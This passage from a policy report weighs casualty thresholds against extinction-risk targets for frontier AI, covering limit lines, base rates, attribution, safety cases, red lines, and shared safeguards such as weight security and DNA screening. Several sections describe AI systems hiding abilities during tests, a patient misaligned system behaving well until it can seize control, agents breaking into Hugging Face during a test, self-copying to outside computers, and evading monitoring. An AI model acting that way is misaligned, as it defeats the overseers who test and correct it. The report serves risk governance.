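highest tolerable yearly frequency of accidents with N or more deaths = C / N^α.

C sets the height of the line and α its steepness. Accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer if α is 1, and a hundred times rarer if α is 2. Both lines in the table pass through HSE's point, so C is 0.01 when α is 1 and 0.5 when α is 2. The lines are extended to a world population of 8 billion.

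| Minimum deaths | Yearly limit, proportional line (α = 1) | Yearly limit, squared line (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 128 billion billion |

Even for ordinary accidents, engineers disagree about what probability to tolerate for a given number of deaths. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey in which limits for 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. For industrial sites, the Netherlands requires an accident with 10 times as many deaths to be 100 times less likely. The usual reason for such a rule is that the public minds one explosion with 1,000 deaths more than 1,000 separate road deaths. But HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn document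 for inspectors of chemical sites, assumed that an accident with 10 times as many deaths need only be 10 times less likely. It noted research questioning any extra weight for scale and favoured comparing expected deaths.

Limit lines can also reject a plant with fewer expected deaths than one they allow. Suppose a plant has a 1-in-4,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills exactly 50 people, and no other risk. It breaks HSE's limit with only 0.0125 expected deaths a year. Another plant could have accidents of every size from 50 to 5,000 deaths, with a curve just below the proportional line, and pass with more than four times as many expected deaths.

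Even the proportional line, extended to all of humanity, allows a yearly extinction risk of only 1 in 800 billion. The superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 is lower than the experts', but it still works out to about 1 in 20,000 a year, or 40 million times the limit. In the model of lone attackers used to forecast bioterrorism, AI could add 0.85 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills about 1.4 million people. That increase is also over the limit for that many deaths, by a factor of more than a million.

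These results don't show that governments should ban AI. HSE restricts its criterion to major industrial sites and warns that it may not suit burst dams or stadium crushes, let alone a toll 160 million times larger. Koessler and colleagues add that greater benefits can justify a higher limit. But a limit on each person's risk can't replace a limit on large disasters. HSE's individual limit for members of the public is a 1-in-10,000 chance of death a year, and an AI system with that annual chance of killing everyone would meet it.

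Proposed limits on the acceptable risk of global catastrophe differ widely. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, recounts that the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of destroying the world had been above three in a million. Hans Bethe, who worked on the bomb, suspected that Compton had made the number up. Kent calculates that a limit consistent with policy on radiation hazards would be about 1 in 1,000 trillion a year, even if future generations were given no value.

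Neither line in the table changes abruptly at extinction. Someone who counts a trillion future lives could treat extinction as a trillion deaths, which would lower the proportional limit to 1 in 100 trillion a year. Extending the squared line to a trillion deaths would prohibit almost any activity that someone could link to extinction, however speculatively. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers this kind of worry by pointing out that the probabilities people claim for AI aren't tiny, but a regulator would still have to decide where to draw the line.

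### From a harm to a test

Because risk estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend using a risk limit to help choose capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on those thresholds. Chin traces the risk from AI-enabled weapons forward, from a model's capability to the release of a weapon and then to deaths. Someone designing a test has to work backward from the deaths. For an AI-assisted epidemic, the links might be:

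1. Outcome. A government decides that a model may add at most a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of an epidemic that kills a million people, or ten expected deaths a year. It has to judge what AI's benefits are worth and which harms count. If it counts only harm within 12 months, it will miss a weapon that takes three years to build.
2. Threat scenario. Analysts imagine a small group with basic training that makes a known virus. They have to choose a few scenarios out of very many, and their estimate leaves out the risk from all the rest.
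3. Capability. Experts judge which ability, such as correcting mistakes in laboratory work, would push the risk above the limit.
4. Evaluation. Testers choose tasks to represent that ability, such as written questions or laboratory work.
5. Safeguard. The company judges how much protection is enough, and how well its filters would withstand people determined to get around them.

Suppose analysts expect 20 groups a year to attempt the attack with an unprotected model, and think the model's help gives each an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of success. The added risk is 1 in 500 a year, or 200 times the limit, so safeguards must stop 99.5% of the attempts. The required share would be 95% with two groups and 99.95% with 200. Governments have the intelligence about attackers and companies know their models, so neither can easily do the whole calculation alone.

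The answer also depends on how the steps of an attack are related. In a five-step attack where half of all attackers could manage each step, about 3% would manage all five if success at each step were independent of the others. If the same people succeeded at every step, 50% would. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop of 22 experts, note that most current risk models treat such quantities as independent, although an AI model that is good at one step is likely to be good at others.

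AI companies have mostly not defined how much risk they would accept. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that none of the 12 companies' policies they scored reached 25% on this criterion. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in the Oxford-led review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that companies use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk. This makes safeguards harder to justify, because nobody has said how low they must bring the risk. No major jurisdiction has decided what failure rate is acceptable for high-risk AI either, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which considers this a public decision and not one for engineers.

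The second link is much weaker for extinction through loss of control. Cybersecurity analysts share a catalogue of the steps real attackers take, but Jackson and colleagues point out that no equivalent exists for loss of control or for biological weapons. Analysts would have to estimate the chance that an AI system would pursue a goal that led it to kill everyone, rather than count hostile groups. They could still test for abilities the system would need, such as evading monitoring.

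### Base rates

Neither extinction nor a pandemic caused with AI's help has a base rate, meaning a frequency observed in the past, but analysts have more indirect evidence about the pandemic. They can study natural epidemics, past attackers and laboratory trials of novices, each of which informs one part of the estimate. They can base fewer parts of an estimate for an AI takeover on observation.

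Industries with strict safety limits usually learn from repeated operation. US aviation rules allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) converts to one in 114,155 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. As a rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that an event is rarer than a limit takes an accident-free record three times as long as the average gap between events at that limit. With 10,000 aircraft always in the air, collecting that record would take about 34 years. If the limit for a million-death disaster were 1 in 100 million a year, it would take 300 million years, because there is only one world to observe.

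If every few years AI caused a disaster that killed 50 or more people, officials could learn within a couple of decades whether such disasters were becoming rarer. The argument that casualty targets are measurable therefore applies mainly to low thresholds, and it weakens long before the threshold reaches a million deaths.

Physicists once had something close to a base rate for extinction. Some people feared that a particle collider in the United States might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon. From this, one group calculated upper limits on the risk over the collider's ten-year life, ranging from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 billion depending on their assumptions. Kent points out that such figures are bounds rather than estimates, so the true risk could be far lower, but the evidence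 can't show that it is. A second group's main bound, 1 in 50 million, was still consistent with 120 expected deaths. AI developers don't have even this kind of evidence, because nothing like AI development has been happening in nature.

Another weakness of very small estimates is that the argument behind them may be flawed. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that an estimate is suspect if the chance of such a flaw is much larger than the estimate. Suppose a company calculates a 1-in-a-billion risk of extinction, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its reasoning is wrong, and if it is wrong, the risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the company's figure. A developer could therefore almost never show that it met the limits at the bottom of the table, however safe its model was.

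### Attribution

Counting deaths from AI requires deciding which deaths AI caused. Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with the "but-for" test from law, under which a model caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose three companies sell equally capable models, and a terrorist uses one of them to make a virus. Each company could argue that its model made no difference, because the terrorist would have used another one, even though the attack would have failed without AI.

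The records are poor as well. Jackson and colleagues report that the usual databases of software vulnerabilities don't normally record AI's part in finding or exploiting them. As people come to use AI for most technical work, investigators will have fewer attacks made without AI to use as a comparison. Trials with volunteers may then be the only way to measure uplift.

After an extinction, nobody would be left to work out what caused it. Identifying the cause would still matter beforehand, because people could learn from a failed AI takeover only if they recognised it as one. If an AI system took down a power grid and the operators blamed a software fault, they would miss the warning, whether the system had been trying to kill 60 people or everyone.

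### Success and gaming

For either target, a decade without a disaster could mean that safeguards worked, that nobody tried to cause one, or that we were lucky. But analysts can sometimes check parts of a model of mass-casualty risk. For example, a randomised trial could test a prediction that AI would triple novices' success at a laboratory task. Jackson and colleagues call this partial validation. They also note that two models can give very different estimates of expected damage and still rank the same safety measure first. That agreement may matter more for funding decisions than an accurate estimate of deaths.

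Companies could game both targets. A company that must keep its estimated risk below a limit has an incentive to underestimate it. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different steps, such as how easily attackers could obtain a pathogen and how easily they could release it. This would work better for a bioweapon attack than for a takeover, whose steps are less clear. A company that claims its model has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction also risks little embarrassment, because nobody would survive an extinction to criticize the estimate.

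Ziosi and colleagues warn that developers measure added risk against different and shifting baselines, such as a rival's latest model. Risk can then build up gradually without any company breaking its rule. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the risk could be almost seven times as high after 20 releases. A fixed baseline, such as the 2021 tools that OpenAI uses in one of its criteria, avoids this drift.

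AI systems could game the measurements too, for example by hiding their abilities during tests. Some researchers use language models instead of human experts to estimate the probabilities in risk models. Jackson and colleagues worry that this is circular, because the systems making the estimates are the same kind as those being assessed.

### The clean-record objection

People who prioritise extinction have a further reason to distrust casualty targets. An AI system with the goal of taking control might behave well until it was strong enough to succeed, because smaller disasters would alert people to the danger. A country could then record no deaths from AI for years while the danger grew.

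A year without accidents can be good evidence that a system isn't misaligned and reckless, but it isn't evidence against a misaligned system patient enough to avoid accidents. Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that its system is safe, a 10% chance that it is misaligned and reckless, and a 10% chance that it is misaligned and patient. Suppose also that a reckless system has a 90% chance of causing a visible accident within a year, and the others cause none. After a year without accidents, the chance that the system is reckless falls to about 1%, but the chance that it is patient rises slightly, to about 11%.

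The usual reply is that the two kinds of disaster require overlapping abilities. A system that couldn't break into a hospital's network or deceive its operators probably couldn't defeat every government on Earth. Developers can test for those abilities before anyone dies, whether or not the system has used them. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to counting past deaths than to capability thresholds derived from a possible death toll.

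However, a system that delays harmful behavior might also game those tests. And the two dangers can require different safeguards even when they involve the same abilities. For example, a filter that blocks a terrorist's request does little to stop a model from acting on its own.

So far, AI systems have not waited for a chance to act undetected. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were noisy enough for the company to notice. That is some reason to expect warnings from systems like today's, but a weak reason to expect them from a system that understands much better what it would lose by giving one.

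### Safety arguments and red lines

Developers can also argue for a system's safety without counting deaths. They can make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system's risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues list three common kinds of argument: the model lacks the ability to do serious harm, controls would prevent harm even if it had the ability, and the model is unlikely to attempt harm. The first gets harder to make as models improve. The third is the most relevant to a patient system and the hardest to support, because such a system would behave well while it waited.

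Unlike a death threshold, a safety case can cover a takeover that kills nobody. But calling a risk "acceptable" still involves an unstated judgement about how much risk to run. Jackson and colleagues caution that safety cases aren't meant to cover every danger or produce probabilities, and they would use risk models to supply some of the evidence.

The argument can also be wrong, as OpenAI's was in September 2026, when a gap in its filtering was enough to defeat it. Safety engineers have a rule that could expose such a weakness without any estimate of probability: "no single failure shall cause loss of life", which Ziosi and colleagues give as an example of a safety goal. Applied to AI, the rule would mean rejecting any safety case that no longer holds if one filter fails.

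Red lines go further and prohibit something outright. Jackson and colleagues compare them with the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines. A country that makes nerve gas breaks the chemical weapons ban even if the gas kills no one. A red line for AI might prohibit releasing a model that can copy itself to outside computers and resist removal. An inspector wouldn't need to predict whether the copies would kill nobody, 60 people or everyone.

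She would still need a test for the ability, and the wording would have to be precise enough for two inspectors to reach the same verdict. Many existing thresholds aren't that precise. Jackson and colleagues single out "meaningful uplift", a common phrase in discussions of biological weapons, as too vague to enforce consistently. Someone also has to decide which abilities to ban, which depends on how bad and how likely people think the outcome would be. With red lines, governments settle the argument about severity when they draw the lines, rather than again for each new model.

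## Safety measures that reduce both kinds of risk

People who disagree about whether to prioritize extinction or mass-casualty harm can still want the same safeguards. For example, a company that prevents thieves from copying its model keeps it from both a terrorist who wants to kill a million people and a cult that wants to kill everyone. If most useful measures reduce both risks, the choice of priority matters less in practice than one would expect from the debate about it.

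### Six measures and how they work

The table lists six measures that people on both sides often support, and shows how each could prevent each kind of disaster.

| Measure | How it prevents mass casualties | How it prevents extinction or disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights from theft | Attackers can't get a copy and train away its refusals | Rivals can't run a copy without oversight, and a model finds it harder to copy itself to outside computers |
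| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | A supplier refuses to sell parts of a dangerous virus to someone with no good reason to have them | The same refusal obstructs a cult that wants to kill everyone, or an AI system that needs a supplier |
| Testing before release | The company learns that a model can help with attacks before the public can use it | The company learns that a model deceives its overseers before trusting it with important work |
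| Incident reporting and outside audits | Other organisations close a security gap before attackers use it | Developers learn from failed escapes, and auditors catch a company that understates the danger |
| Human authority over nuclear decisions, with crisis hotlines | Leaders have a chance to recognise a false alarm before anyone launches | Fewer nuclear wars mean fewer chances of permanent collapse, and an AI system can't use the weapons to take power |
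| Alignment research | Models don't attack hospitals or power grids on their own initiative | Models don't try to take control, even when they could succeed |

Nobody has measured how many deaths any of these measures prevents. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study expected mitigation to make catastrophes less likely, but they were judging unspecified policies. The evidence is better on whether companies apply the measures properly and what happens when they don't.

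**Weight security.** A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring. In a 2024 report for the research institute RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five levels of protection against such theft. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct attack methods in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report matches these methods to attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states.

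In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026). Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that level three keeps out criminal gangs but not skilled government hackers, and that the ratings came from two unnamed people. If those people are right, the companies' current security does more to stop a terrorist group from stealing a model than to stop a government from stealing one and joining a race to build more powerful models.

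Even strong security for a model's weights doesn't stop people from copying its abilities in other ways. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to US agencies, six Chinese firms had extracted abilities from leading American models by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. RAND separately warns that the ideas behind a model are harder to protect than its weights, because they can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. Some developers also publish their weights, so anyone can copy those models without stealing them.

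Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders by comparing each sequence with those of known pathogens and checking who the customer is. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, which depends on getting that DNA. The case for screening is that it blocks a step many attackers would need, but claims about how many it would stop rest only on argument. Some attackers would find a supplier that didn't screen.

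Forecasts give a rough idea of how much screening would reduce each kind of risk. Suppose it prevented a tenth of all disasters from engineered pathogens this century. The specialists' estimates in the 2022 forecasting tournament imply that it would cut the chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity by 0.3 percentage points and the chance of extinction by 0.1 points. The superforecasters' estimates imply cuts of 0.08 and 0.001 points. The implied benefits differ about fourfold for mass death and a hundredfold for extinction, but both groups have reason to support screening.

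**Testing.** OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities after testing the model. This is evidence that testing changes what a company does, but not that the restrictions prevented an attack. Testing usually takes place shortly before release, which suits misuse better than loss of control, because the public gets a model only when it is released, while a model can escape months earlier. The models that broke into Hugging Face were never meant for release. Testing can also create danger, since that break-in began during a test.

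OpenAI seems to have accepted this point. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company said it aspires to safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

**Reporting and audits.** The evidence here is a little more direct, because a disclosed incident, the Hugging Face break-in, helped persuade OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring samples every token (a word or piece of a word) that a model processes, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This would help against both a model that escapes and a criminal who uses one for hacking.

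There is less evidence about audits. Anthropic promises an outside review of a risk report if two conditions are met: the report covers a model that has passed the company's threshold for automated research, and the public version leaves out information needed to judge the risk. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. It describes the arrangement as an experiment.

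**Nuclear decisions.** A hotline could stop a misattributed cyberattack from leading to war by letting the wrongly accused government deny responsibility before its rival retaliates, though the rival might not believe the denial. In war games, language models' advice was inconsistent and sometimes favoured nuclear strikes, which supports leaving the decision to use nuclear weapons to people. But no experiment compares real crises with and without these protections.

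Keeping nuclear weapons under human control could save many lives but would probably reduce existential risk only slightly. If it lowered the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century from 5% to 4%, Ord's estimates imply that existential risk would fall by only about 0.02 percentage points. It might also prevent an AI system from using nuclear threats to gain power, although this benefit is supported only by argument, not by evidence. The benefit would disappear if leaders kept formal authority but approved whatever their AI systems recommended.

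**Alignment research** tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Companies can observe some progress in tests, and Astra behaved better than its predecessor in most of OpenAI's tests. Such results are useful evidence about models that people can still correct, but much weaker evidence about a system able to defeat everyone who opposed it. Alignment also helps against misuse only if the intended goals include refusing dangerous requests, since a model that obeyed every user would obey terrorists too.

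### Similar measures at higher standards

Companies' safeguard tables show the same overlap. For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make their safeguards hard to bypass and guard against opportunistic theft. For models that could help create new weapons, it recommends "similar measures" but "to a higher standard", strong enough to resist well-funded teams. It thinks this probably requires about level four on RAND's scale, which is higher than the Financial Times' sources rated either company.

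Once its AI systems reach the threshold for automated research, a developer should be able to withstand attackers backed by the most powerful states. To prevent sabotage by AI systems, Anthropic recommends limiting what each system can access, reviewing its code, monitoring its behaviour and gathering evidence that it doesn't deceive people. For automated research it recommends the same precautions "to a greater degree", because by then AI systems might be producing much of the evidence about their own safety.

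OpenAI requires the same High standard of security for models that reach the High level in biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement. The first two concern attacks that could kill thousands of people, and OpenAI ties the third to human control. All three also carry the same instruction to halt development at the Critical level. In its table, however, OpenAI asks for safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity but not in self-improvement, where malicious customers are not the main worry.

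When OpenAI suspected that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, it said it was following the approach it had taken to biology in June 2025, with stronger safeguards, more testing, outside experts and extra security. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a single set of protections against "misuse and misalignment at scale" for models in public use. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise covers alignment, detection, capability limits and access control together.

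All this is evidence that companies expect the same kinds of safeguards to serve both purposes, but not that the safeguards work. Companies also have their own reasons to prefer one system to two.

### Choosing between two measures

A funder who can afford only one measure has to compare them. Suppose that, for the same cost, two programmes would have these effects over a decade:

- DNA screening cuts the chance of an attack that kills a million people by 2 percentage points, and the chance of extinction by 0.001 points.
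- Weight security cuts the chance of such an attack by 1 point, and the chance of extinction by 0.005 points.

All the numbers are invented. Let w be the number of million-death attacks that would be as bad as one extinction. Screening is then worth 2 + 0.001w and weight security is worth 1 + 0.005w. The two are equal when

w = (2 − 1) / (0.005 − 0.001) = 250.

The funder should choose screening below 250 and weight security above it. The table shows how the choice depends on one's view of what extinction would destroy.

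| What the funder counts | w | Value of screening | Value of weight security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans alive today, if all the attack's victims are American | 330 | 2.33 | 2.65 |
| Everyone alive today | 8,000 | 10 | 41 |
| Everyone alive today and 30 billion future people | 38,000 | 40 | 191 |
| Everyone alive today and 1 trillion future people | 1,008,000 | 1,010 | 5,041 |

Securing model weights ranks first in every row, even though the importance given to extinction varies by a factor of about 3,000 between rows. A government that counts only its own living citizens and a philosopher who counts a trillion future lives would fund the same programme, so they don't need to agree about future generations to make this decision.

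The funders would have to argue about what the programmes achieve. If weight security cut the chance of extinction by 0.0011 points instead of 0.005, it would rank above screening only if the weight placed on extinction exceeded 10,000. The funder who counts everyone alive today would then choose screening, while anyone who added 30 billion future people would still choose weight security. If the cut were only 0.0005 points, screening would be better at preventing both disasters and would rank first at any weight. A tenfold disagreement about how much weight security reduces extinction risk is enough to produce all three results. The forecasters in the tournament disagreed by much more than that about extinction from engineered pathogens.

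### Limits of the overlap

Some measures address almost entirely one kind of risk. Preventing an AI system from sabotaging the training of its successors may save nobody this decade, but it could prevent a takeover by a later model. DNA screening would do little against a takeover that relied on hacking, persuasion and control of factories. Weight security also has a narrower role than it first appears to. When Anthropic revised its security standard in May 2025, it reasoned that large numbers of people were more likely to get dangerous help through a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's refusals on all topics, than through theft. It also reasoned that the main danger from automated research was sabotage by AI systems already inside the company. The six measures don't address every route to disempowerment. Extreme concentration of power was one of the five risks that Saeri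 and colleagues' experts still put above 10% after mitigation, and a government that used well-secured, obedient AI to rule permanently might pass every test in the table.

### What the choice of target still decides

People proposed these six measures partly because they reduce both kinds of risk, so the sample makes agreement look more common than it is. A list that included refuges for a few thousand survivors, better hospital backup generators and a ban on superintelligence would produce much less agreement. People who agree that a measure is worthwhile can also disagree about how much to spend on it.

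People who fear loss of control and people who fear terrorists would both say they support monitoring, but they would spend the money differently. Constantin reports that OpenAI now requires its expensive new monitoring system for all reinforcement learning on models above a certain capability. The first group would want that money spent on watching models in training, before anyone outside can use them, while the second would rather spend more of it on watching customers' requests. Similarly, level-three security may be enough for someone worried about criminal gangs, but someone worried about a race between states has reason to pay for level four or five.

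The choice of target also affects how urgent the work is. If a government introduces DNA screening five years late, it loses five years of protection but still benefits afterwards. Alignment research that succeeds after a permanent takeover comes too late to help, so people who expect a takeover soon think there is little time to do it. People who expect one later might reasonably spend the next few years on epidemics and then return to alignment. The two groups could agree on what each measure achieves and still disagree about which to do first, because they expect a takeover at different times.

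People also disagree about publishing model weights, depending on which risk they fear most. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that China has embraced open-weight models, which anyone can download. Someone who mainly fears an AI-assisted epidemic has a strong reason to oppose publishing the most capable models, because nobody can recall them. But someone who fears that a few companies or officials will take permanent power might welcome publication, since it would give more people control over the technology, while secrecy could protect the group they fear. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, describes two open letters from the summer of 2026, one about the importance of open-weight models and the other calling for control over the pace of AI development.

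People who prioritise preventing extinction and people who prioritise preventing mass-casualty harm are likely to disagree about how much to slow AI development. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for independent assessments, stronger cyber defences and "pacing the frontier". It makes detailed proposals on cybersecurity but defers those on pacing. Few people oppose better defences, but a pause would delay medicines and profits as well as dangers. Someone who counts only people alive today, as Bostrom's models do, would therefore usually accept a much shorter delay than someone who gives great weight to future generations.

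Suppose two officials vote for a six-month pause after an AI-assisted attack. By its end, the companies have fixed the filters that failed, but researchers still can't tell whether the next model would resist human control. The official who wanted to prevent another attack votes to end the pause, and the one who wanted to prevent a takeover votes to extend it.
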